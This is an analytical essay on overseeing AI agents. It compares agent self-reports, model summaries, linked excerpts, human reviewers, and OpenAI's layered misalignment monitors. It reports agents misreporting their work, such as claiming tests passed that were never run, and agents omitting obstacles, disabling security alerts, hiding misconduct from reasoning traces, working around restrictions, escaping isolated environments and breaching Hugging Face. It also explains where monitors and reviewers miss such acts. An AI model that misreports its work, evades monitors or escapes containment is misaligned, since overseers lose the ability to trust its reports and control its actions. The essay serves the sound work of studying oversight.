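The probability that a detail survives depends on what the summarising model treats as important. The model will almost certainly mention that an agent deleted a customer database. It might mention only half the time that the agent opened a settings file to run one last test, and then that detail would reach the supervisor in one case out of eight. If the agent did this in twenty places and each mention survived or was lost independently, the chance of at least one reaching the supervisor would be about 93%. But the losses may not be independent, because a model that treats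 such files as routine will leave out all twenty, just as the novel summaries left out the small signs of resentment.

### Harms that appear only in aggregate

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that scores one interaction at a time will rate each click as harmless, however many there are.

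*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic supplemented its classifiers. A model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model then reads them together, usually one user's at a time, and reports on the types of use and any possible harms. It also assigns a level of harm, which staff use to decide which cases to review, and cites representative interactions so that staff can check the originals.

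The instructions list known harms with examples and also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. For instance, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions, some from real users and some from staged misuse, with the originals. They rated whether each summary was accurate and complete as "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no". Counting "yes" and "mostly" as passes, 96% were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The post doesn't give the number of summaries, and the raters worked for Anthropic, whose model wrote them.

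If the 98% figure holds more widely, about four of the summaries for a user with 200 interactions will lack something important. This hardly affects the detection of a click farm, because the other 196 summaries still describe clicking. But an omission matters a great deal if only one of the 200 requests was dangerous and its summary left out the dangerous part. Hierarchical summarisation is therefore good at finding a pattern that is the main content of each interaction, but much less suited to finding a single unusual event or a pattern made up of details that each look too small to mention.

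Sumers and colleagues found the second-level summaries harder to assess because they contain broader inferences. When a reviewer agreed that a summary pointed to a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team found these summaries highly reliable but didn't publish a reliability figure. This procedure checks summaries that report a violation more thoroughly than those that don't. If a first-level summary leaves out the only sign of a harm, the second-level summary gives the reviewer no reason to open the original interactions.

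### What agents put in their own reports

A developer who hands a task to a coding agent usually comes back to a summary that the agent wrote. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used such agents, 83% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code, and compared the agent's final report with the plan it had announced and with the log of its tool calls, which the agent doesn't write.

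The sessions had a median of 59 tool calls, and the reports a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of its session's calls. The researchers also had a model list, from the report alone, the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Scored against the log, the lists averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean that a list contained every action and nothing else.

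Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one call, so four claims can cover at most four calls out of 59, or 7%. A reader who correctly infers four actions out of 59 scores only 0.13. Yet a sentence like "I corrected the rounding in the invoice totals" may be a fair account of twenty calls that read and edited code. The measures also give deleting a folder the same weight as opening a file. An omission rate of about 90% therefore doesn't mean the reports left out 90% of what mattered to the developers.

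The reports' specific claims are more worrying. Nearly a third of them concerned outcomes, such as whether the tests pass. In one example that the researchers checked by hand, the agent reported that all tests pass, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another report, the agent said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agents may have believed they had reached these results and reported them as if they had observed them.

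They also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action, then calculated

repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L),

where C is the largest share of the report's steps that also occur, in the same order, in the other sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read some code, change it and run the tests. It reads the code, changes it, reads another file and stops, but reports that it changed the code and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan and only one is in the log, so the repair score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan.

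The median score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the work. But the score rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the greatest departures, reports usually resembled the plan more than the work.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be positive. When the agent leaves its plan, the score can be positive or negative, and the definition doesn't explain why it was so often positive in those sessions. The researchers don't conclude that the agents meant to mislead. Still, the report is a poor guide for a supervisor in the very sessions where the agent left its plan, and agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps.

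Newer models may not do better. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

In this study, another model was unreliable at checking the report against the log. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judged whether the logs supported the agents' claims. On a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person who could not see its verdicts accepted 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, as it accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected seven that the person accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported. A stronger model might have done better, but a company that plans to use one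 should run the same comparison first.

### A summary by another model

The system in *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which diagnoses why agents failed, does more to prepare the transcript before a model analyses it. A program first turns the transcript into a table with one row per step and separate columns for the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. A model then shortens any cell that exceeds a set length. Because it treats each cell separately, it can shorten a long tool result without removing the step. In the invoice run, the table would still have a row for the call that opened the settings file, even if the shortened contents no longer included the password.

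A second component looks for the main error in each run and its likely cause. A third counts the errors that recur across runs and writes a report. The report includes an appendix with the tables for the runs it mentions.

The researchers collected 150 failed runs by the model GLM-4.6, fifty each from web research, tool use and coding. They compared TraceSIR's reports with reports that Claude Code wrote about the same runs, using the same two underlying models for both systems. Six specialists rated the reports without knowing which system had written them. They gave marks for structure, the errors identified, the explanation of causes, the suggested improvements and overall usefulness, which added up to a score out of 100:

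| Type of task | Claude Code, GLM-5 | TraceSIR, GLM-5 | Claude Code, Claude 4.6 | TraceSIR, Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 55 | 65 | 66 | 81 |
| Tool use | 40 | 53 | 74 | 77 |
| Coding | 57 | 62 | 77 | 89 |

TraceSIR did better in all six pairs, by nearly ten points on average. A better model helped at least as much, since Claude Code with Claude 4.6 beat TraceSIR with GLM-5 narrowly on web research and by a wide margin on the other two. When language models instead of people rated the reports, TraceSIR again did better in all six pairs, but its average lead fell from ten points to less than two with Claude 4.6 and rose from about nine points to about thirteen with GLM-5.

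The specialists, who work on agents, found the reports more useful and better supported, but their ratings don't measure what share of the errors the reports caught. Every run in the test had failed, so the system had to explain a known failure. The invoice agent's supervisor has a harder task, because that run appears to have succeeded.

### Finding the decisions worth checking

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder task by giving a monitor an agent's work and having it find the decisions the user should verify, along with the evidence for each.

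One part of their test uses 100 real coding sessions from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. In each session, the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as a cleanup that would delete saved data. The researchers cut the transcript just before the objection. They marked the decision and the smallest set of paragraphs and tool calls sufficient to judge it. After two rounds of review, the human reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100.

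The other two parts use software projects instead of transcripts. In one, the researchers deleted 484 conditions from the task descriptions, and the monitor had to notice where the code decided something the description left open. In the other, they made 500 changes that contradicted the description, such as having a scoring program accept answers with similar meanings when it should have required an exact match. They kept only changes that the existing tests did not detect.

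The researchers then compared monitors that received the original material with monitors that received an organised version, prepared by a program that doesn't use a language model. From a software project, the program picks out code that matches the task description and code directly connected to that code. In a transcript, it groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and sorts the groups by task. Each passage keeps its original wording and a reference to its source.

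Monitors given selected excerpts often did better than monitors given everything. On the altered programs, the average score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.41 to 0.56, and all eight models tested improved. On the transcripts, every model also cited at least one correct piece of evidence in more sessions, but the average rose only from about 50% to 56%. The method may help less on transcripts because it mainly rearranges them and leaves little out.

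Monitors' performance depends heavily on how a program selects the excerpts. Sun and colleagues also tested an adapted version of RepoGraph, an older method for picking out related code, and monitors usually did worse with its selections than with the whole project. Even the best result on the transcripts was 61%, so in 39 of 100 sessions the monitor cited none of the evidence that the reviewers considered necessary. They add that a monitor can get better at locating evidence while getting worse at explaining what it means.

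They also built the method into a review step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused stored responses. In another, a model's score had improved because some of the validation data had ended up in the training data. Codex told the user about the problem in all five tasks with the review step and in none without it. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the results don't indicate how often the review step would help in ordinary work.

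### Choosing between the three

None of these studies compared an agent's own report, another model's summary and linked excerpts on the same transcripts. Their scores can't be compared across studies, because a specialist's rating of a report and the share of sessions with a correct citation measure different things. The public collection of coding sessions would suit a direct comparison, since two of the studies already use it and it records where users objected.

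In the invoice run, the agent's own report did not mention the live database. Another model summarising the run might mention it, particularly if asked about passwords, but might also describe the last test as routine. An excerpt could show the call that opened the settings file, but the developer would still have to recognise what the call meant.

References to the source make any of the three easier to check. Anthropic's second-level summaries already cite interactions, and TraceSIR attaches the structured runs. For agents' own reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose software that links each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marks the claim if the log contains no such action. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning whenever the agent had not run the tests. This would catch false or unsupported claims, but references don't help the reader find an event that the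 text never mentions. By the earlier counting argument, every short text omits some events, so a supervisor also needs to occasionally check transcripts whose summaries look harmless.

### Whether a monitor does better with more text

Automated monitors read quickly, so they could be given everything. OpenAI's December 2025 monitorability study partly supports doing this, since its monitors did better with longer reasoning traces and far worse without any.

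Sun and colleagues found that monitors scored lower on longer inputs. They divided the coding sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of three monitors that read the original transcripts. The monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions, where inputs were typically roughly 9,500 tokens, and in 42% of the longest, where they were typically roughly 86,000. Organising the longest transcripts raised the 42% figure by eleven percentage points. Long sessions may also contain decisions that are harder to recognise, so length may not account for the whole decline. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to add irrelevant material to the same session and test the monitor again.

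These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. A model that reasons for longer may write down more of what a monitor needs, while a long session adds files and tool results unrelated to the decision being checked.

A result from the UK AI Security Institute is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's study. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor records of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it received only the log of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning trace.

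The system card doesn't give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor did worse. If there were only a few dozen, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 32 percentage points. Exame suggests that a well-written explanation can make an action look acceptable when the monitor should investigate it. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether it's correct. The magazine also gives no false alarm rate. If the monitor flagged fewer harmless records too, it may simply have required stronger evidence to flag anything, and a lower threshold might catch some of the violations it missed.

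The choice of monitor also limits the results, because the monitor belongs to the same family as the model it checked, and the institute warns that related models may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company might have benefited from the full reasoning.

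The simulation may also differ from ordinary use. In a November study of six of its models, OpenAI counted how often they wrote that they suspected a test. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex. Reasoning traces from a simulation may therefore contain such statements more often than the traces a monitor would read in a company's everyday traffic.

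Exame also cites research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught problems it missed when given only the actions, so the institute's result doesn't justify withholding the reasoning from monitors in general. A company could run its monitor on every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send people anything that either run flags. On the institute's records, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, assuming both figures come from the same set. It would also double the cost of monitoring and produce at least as many false alarms as either run alone.

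## Experiments with people who read agent transcripts

A monitor can take in a whole transcript, even if it overlooks things. The people who use agents rarely try to read that much.

### How people review an agent's work

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers who use agents how they review the results. Thirteen skim the outputs and focus on those that look important, and twelve ask the agent follow-up questions. Only two read everything from beginning to end. Half said their agents produce more than they can fully review.

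Software developers have similar habits, according to two studies cited in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's literature review. Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seventeen developers, who said they spot-check agents' work and rely on rules of thumb. Carlos Rafael Catalan and colleagues studied four software engineers in a paper whose title begins "I'm not reading all of that". The engineers paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

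*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two of the shortcuts that developers took in Dhanorkar's study. The developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of reading, but agents often drop planned steps, and the invoice agent's last test passed only because it ran against real customers' data.

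Spot-checking is a good way to estimate how common a problem is but a poor way to find a single event. A developer who opens five of an agent's 59 tool calls at random has about an 8% chance of seeing a particular one. Developers don't choose at random, but the agent's own report gives them little help in choosing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports from sessions in which developers later changed or removed the agent's code with reports from other sessions. After adjusting for length, they found that the first group left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the work, far too little for a developer to notice.

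### Reading a list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on whether people notice an agent's mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser for the user. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

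In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Among the finished attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium.

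Some of these errors were visible to anyone who looked. One participant read in the log that the basket held three items and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right price. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

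Participants found the display verbose and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer or checked the steps only when something in the answer looked wrong. Everyone used the same display, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the display and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and filled them in by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A citation display gave a short written account with links to screenshots. A specification had a checklist of requirements (for example, that a search for train tickets covered only Fridays) and a list of the agent's assumptions (for example, that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests).

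Participants judged from finished runs whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as right for some questions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citation display and 15 of 23 with the specification. When the agent's answer was right, they judged correctly in 33 of 36 cases across the three displays. The specification took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each display had its own questions, so easier questions may partly explain the specification's higher score.

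Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent opened the right website and looked up a price, but not whether the price was for the right day. The mere presence of evidence reassured other participants, and some did not open all the screenshots that supported a claim.

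Leaving out the process made it hard for several participants to see how the items in the specification or the citation display fitted together. Participants went back to the full list of steps eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. All twelve ranked the displays by overall preference, and the original, which shows every step, came last. Eight also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the original came first on average.

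### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full list of steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the participant to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half the answers were wrong, and the errors came from real runs of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

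| | Original display | Checklist linked to the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when identifying a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when identifying a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

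The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the original. Accuracy rose slightly only because they did better on the right answers, two of which they had rejected with the original display.

The change in confidence is more worrying than the lack of improvement. With the original display, participants who accepted a right answer were 1.4 points more confident than those who accepted a wrong one. A company could have used this difference, for example by asking for a second review whenever a supervisor felt unsure. With the new display, participants who accepted a wrong answer were as confident as those who accepted a right one.

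All of these results are uncertain because the study had twelve participants. The time saved on wrong answers was 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 1.54 to a loss of 0.12. The increase in participants' confidence when they missed errors was 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from almost zero to 1.88. The results are also consistent with a useful improvement in accuracy. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

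The way the researchers filled in the checklist may explain some of the misplaced confidence. They followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent wrote that it was met, even if it was not. An automated version of the checklist could avoid some of these false ticks, but it would also make other mistakes.

Some of the wrong answers were also incomplete rather than false. The agent was asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined, and it named one person, when there were three. A participant could confirm everything the agent had written about that person and still miss the error, because finding it required looking up the rest of the board. One participant said that they could check individual facts, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should. Participants often checked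 arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to recognise, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Showing the directions an agent dropped

Suh and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, designed Atlas for researchers who return to a run after hours away. They first interviewed twelve people who use agents for research. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that one faulty condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because an expert could see the result was suspicious.

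Atlas draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each point is one turn by the agent. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and the reason it recorded for ruling each one out. Clicking a point opens a card that describes what the agent did there, what it produced and how this was meant to serve the goal. The user can also arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings from the run in a table, on a timeline or in several other ways, and trace each one back to the decision that led to it.

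In the evaluation of Atlas, 14 researchers each submitted two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average. A typical run took 16 turns and produced 170 items, including papers and hypotheses. It deferred 22 directions and ruled out six. Participants reviewed one run with Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer. They had about twenty minutes for each run, or about seven seconds per item.

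All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, giving it a median rating of 6.0, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. Their median workload rating was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. The ordinary workspace also recorded the dropped directions, but in the running text of the chat, where participants often failed to find them. This is good evidence that layout matters even when the information is the same.

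However, Suh and colleagues measured only participants' self-reported understanding and effort. They did not test whether anyone found more errors, and they say the study doesn't show that people verified the work better. The strongest effect was on participants' confidence in choosing what to do next, but given the Magentic-UI results, higher confidence is weak evidence that people are judging the work better.

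Six participants then used Atlas for about a week, and one of them caught an error with it. The agent's chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data.

Like the transcript, the tree contains only the options the agent recorded. Two participants in the week-long trial looked for the reasoning behind a branching decision and found only the path the agent had taken. The tree is still a good starting point for a supervisor who wants to know whether there was a safer option.

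### Texts that seem complete

People also prefer summaries to raw traces, for reasons that may have little to do with accuracy. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people to rate the reasoning behind answers to simple questions, each based on a few facts about a person. A quarter read raw traces from DeepSeek's R1. The others read summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations that a model wrote afterwards, or short correct traces from a program that picks out the relevant facts.

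On a scale from 1 to 5, the raw traces averaged about 3.4. The summaries scored around 4.5 on most questions, and people who read them reported less effort and frustration. When participants rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps and missing steps, raw traces scored 3.3 and summaries 4.5, although a summary leaves out much of the trace. People who had seen only the summary could not know what was missing. Participants did not have to find errors, so a high score means that a text seemed clear and complete to them.

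The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw traces, while the program's traces, which people rated highest on nearly every question, did worse than the summaries and explanations. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve performance and write separate explanations for users. Separate explanations would suit someone who wants to understand an answer, but a supervisor looking for misconduct would then depend on text written to be easy to follow, which could be just as convincing if it left out the misconduct.

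### What research on attention predicts

Mitchell and colleagues expect supervision to get worse as people do more of it. Their argument draws on decades of research on pilots, control-room operators and others who work with automated systems. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They become complacent about a system that usually works. People who approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

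This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as colonoscopy, where doctors became less skilled after using AI. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person using a search engine only has to judge the results, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan with many steps. That is a real difference, but nobody has yet shown how much people get worse at supervising agents over months, and the Magentic-UI sessions, which lasted an hour, were too short to measure it.

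Their argument is also a reason not to choose a display by how much people like it. One way to reduce automation bias is to have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. If so, people could miss the most with the displays they find easiest.

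If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could make the problem worse. Agents would learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that people approve quickly, which would encourage people to check less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

Preventing bad actions may be more reliable than expecting people to correct them. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's literature review, Chaoran Chen and colleagues compared several ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they could correct them.

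### Testing supervisors on rare and hidden problems

The Magentic-UI studies are the only ones described here that measured whether people found agents' errors, and their tasks were much easier than a supervisor's. Participants judged answers to short factual questions, not long transcripts. They had experience using agents but did not supervise them professionally. Half the answers in the third study were wrong, which gave people good reason to be suspicious, while a supervisor might see hundreds of acceptable runs in a row. The errors also came from an agent that was trying to answer the question. Nobody had to decide whether an agent had been allowed to do something, or find an action that it had tried to hide.

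A better experiment would use transcripts of about 100,000 tokens and people who review agents' work for a living. Researchers could produce the transcripts by running coding agents in isolated copies of real software projects. Most runs would be ordinary. In the rest, the agent would make an honest mistake, or do something unauthorised and either report it openly or conceal it in both its reasoning and its report. The researchers would have to instruct the agent to take the unauthorised actions, and an agent that misbehaved of its own accord might hide its actions differently.

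Each supervisor would get twenty minutes per transcript, enough to read about 6% of it. One group would start from the agent's own report, another from a different model's summary, and a third from excerpts linked to their source, and all three could open the full transcript. The researchers would record whether supervisors noticed the problem and could identify the step where it occurred, how often they raised false alarms, and how confident they were. They should report results separately for each kind of problem, because a display that helps people find honest mistakes could also make a concealed action look acceptable. A few additional supervisors would get a full day per transcript, to measure how many of the problems a person can recognise at all.

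The experiment would take many hours because problems have to be rare. Researchers would need about 170 flawed transcripts for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% of problems found, at the usual 5% significance level. With three displays and one flawed transcript in ten, that makes 5,100 reviews and 1,700 hours of work. A hundred supervisors could do it in 17 hours each. Spreading those hours over several weeks would also show whether they became less careful. The experiment would need somewhat more reviews than this because judgements by the same person are not independent, and testing each kind of problem separately would take even more transcripts.

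A company that already pays people to review transcripts could get part of the answer for much less money. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. They cite research on airport security, where equipment inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the figures to judge employees' performance.

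## What AI companies' monitoring passes to human reviewers

The staff who review agents at an AI company rarely choose which transcripts they read. Automated monitors scan nearly all the transcripts first and send on a few. Even careful reviewers can't catch problems in the cases that the monitors drop.

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI calls this arrangement offline monitoring because the review happens after the agent has acted. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about their own offline monitoring.

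### One model reading tens of millions of transcripts

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning trace, and graded suspicious cases by severity. OpenAI said this monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes.

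IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's results for the monitor's first five months. The monitor read tens of millions of transcripts and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations. Members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed those conversations, many of which came from colleagues deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

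A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, which a small team can handle. If the total was 20 million transcripts, one in 20,000 produced such an alert. For all the others, OpenAI relied on the monitor. The absence of top-level alerts could therefore mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor failed to detect scheming in the transcripts.

OpenAI reported, as evidence that the monitor worked, that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and some that they had not. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If agents misbehaved 100 times and employees noticed the 20 most blatant cases, a monitor that flagged those 20 and 5 others would fit OpenAI's description but miss 75.

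### From a cheap screen to a person

OpenAI has since replaced the single reader with several layers of checks, which it described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The checks that use the least computing power come first, and each later one uses more on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes them one by one. To see how they work together, suppose the invoice agent had been working inside OpenAI when it opened the settings file and ran its test on the live database.

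The screening starts with activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, which causes many false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, so the invoice run would have a one-in-twenty chance of going further even if the probes didn't flag it. For some kinds of work, OpenAI skips the probes and has the next layer read the activity directly.

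That next layer is a model that checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It would probably detect the password but might not be able to determine whether the developer had allowed the agent to use it.

An investigating agent then examines the cases the reviewer flags. It can look up the purpose of the task, read the monitored agent's earlier transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents, which may need somebody to intervene, and another for behaviour that researchers may want to study even if it poses no immediate risk. In the invoice case, the security investigator could check the developer's original request and find that it gave no permission to use the live database.

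For sensitive work, one more automated stage compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training staff within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the agent's work automatically.

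By the time a case reaches a human responder, several programs have judged it suspicious and one has written an account of what happened. The responder can check this account against the logs and the affected systems. But if the investigator program wrongly concludes that a case is harmless, no person sees it unless a later audit finds it.

OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every workload, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the company's monitoring system. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

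An agent can also stop alerts from reaching human reviewers without meaning to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications.

OpenAI keeps the monitors' verdicts out of its models' training rewards. If a model received a lower reward whenever its trace revealed misconduct, it might learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it in the trace. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this, so when a training run triggers a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. This means training continues to reward some behaviour that OpenAI knows is bad, but reviewers can still use the traces.

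A version of the system also monitors some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Instead, it can pause the conversation for the user to review, though the user gave the agent the task and may be inclined to let it finish. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

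In July 2026 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour to its October monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have been early enough to stop them.

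OpenAI reported these times itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so a failure would have been surprising. An incident the designers had never seen would be a harder test. The misalignment monitors were not running during the original evaluation, so the replay shows what they could have added, but there is no original performance to compare it with.

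OpenAI had tried something similar before on a smaller scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused internal access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions, then added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to examine it.

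OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a few environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. A security officer elsewhere might have rated that as more severe. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so part of the improvement could be chance.

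Using a recording, as OpenAI did in October, removes this problem because the agents do exactly what they did before. But a recording cannot show how the agents would have reacted if a responder had blocked one route and left another open.

A live case from September is better evidence, because both the monitors and the human reviewer had to act before the outcome was known. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning until it had strengthened the containment. However, this is one success reported by the company, and such an account would not include an escape that no monitor noticed.

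Even a prompt alert helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not have to stop. Such a decision must be difficult in a test of hacking skills, where agents are supposed to do things that look like hacking. Thirty hours' notice of the breach would not have been enough if staff had made the same decision again.

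### Anthropic's monitoring

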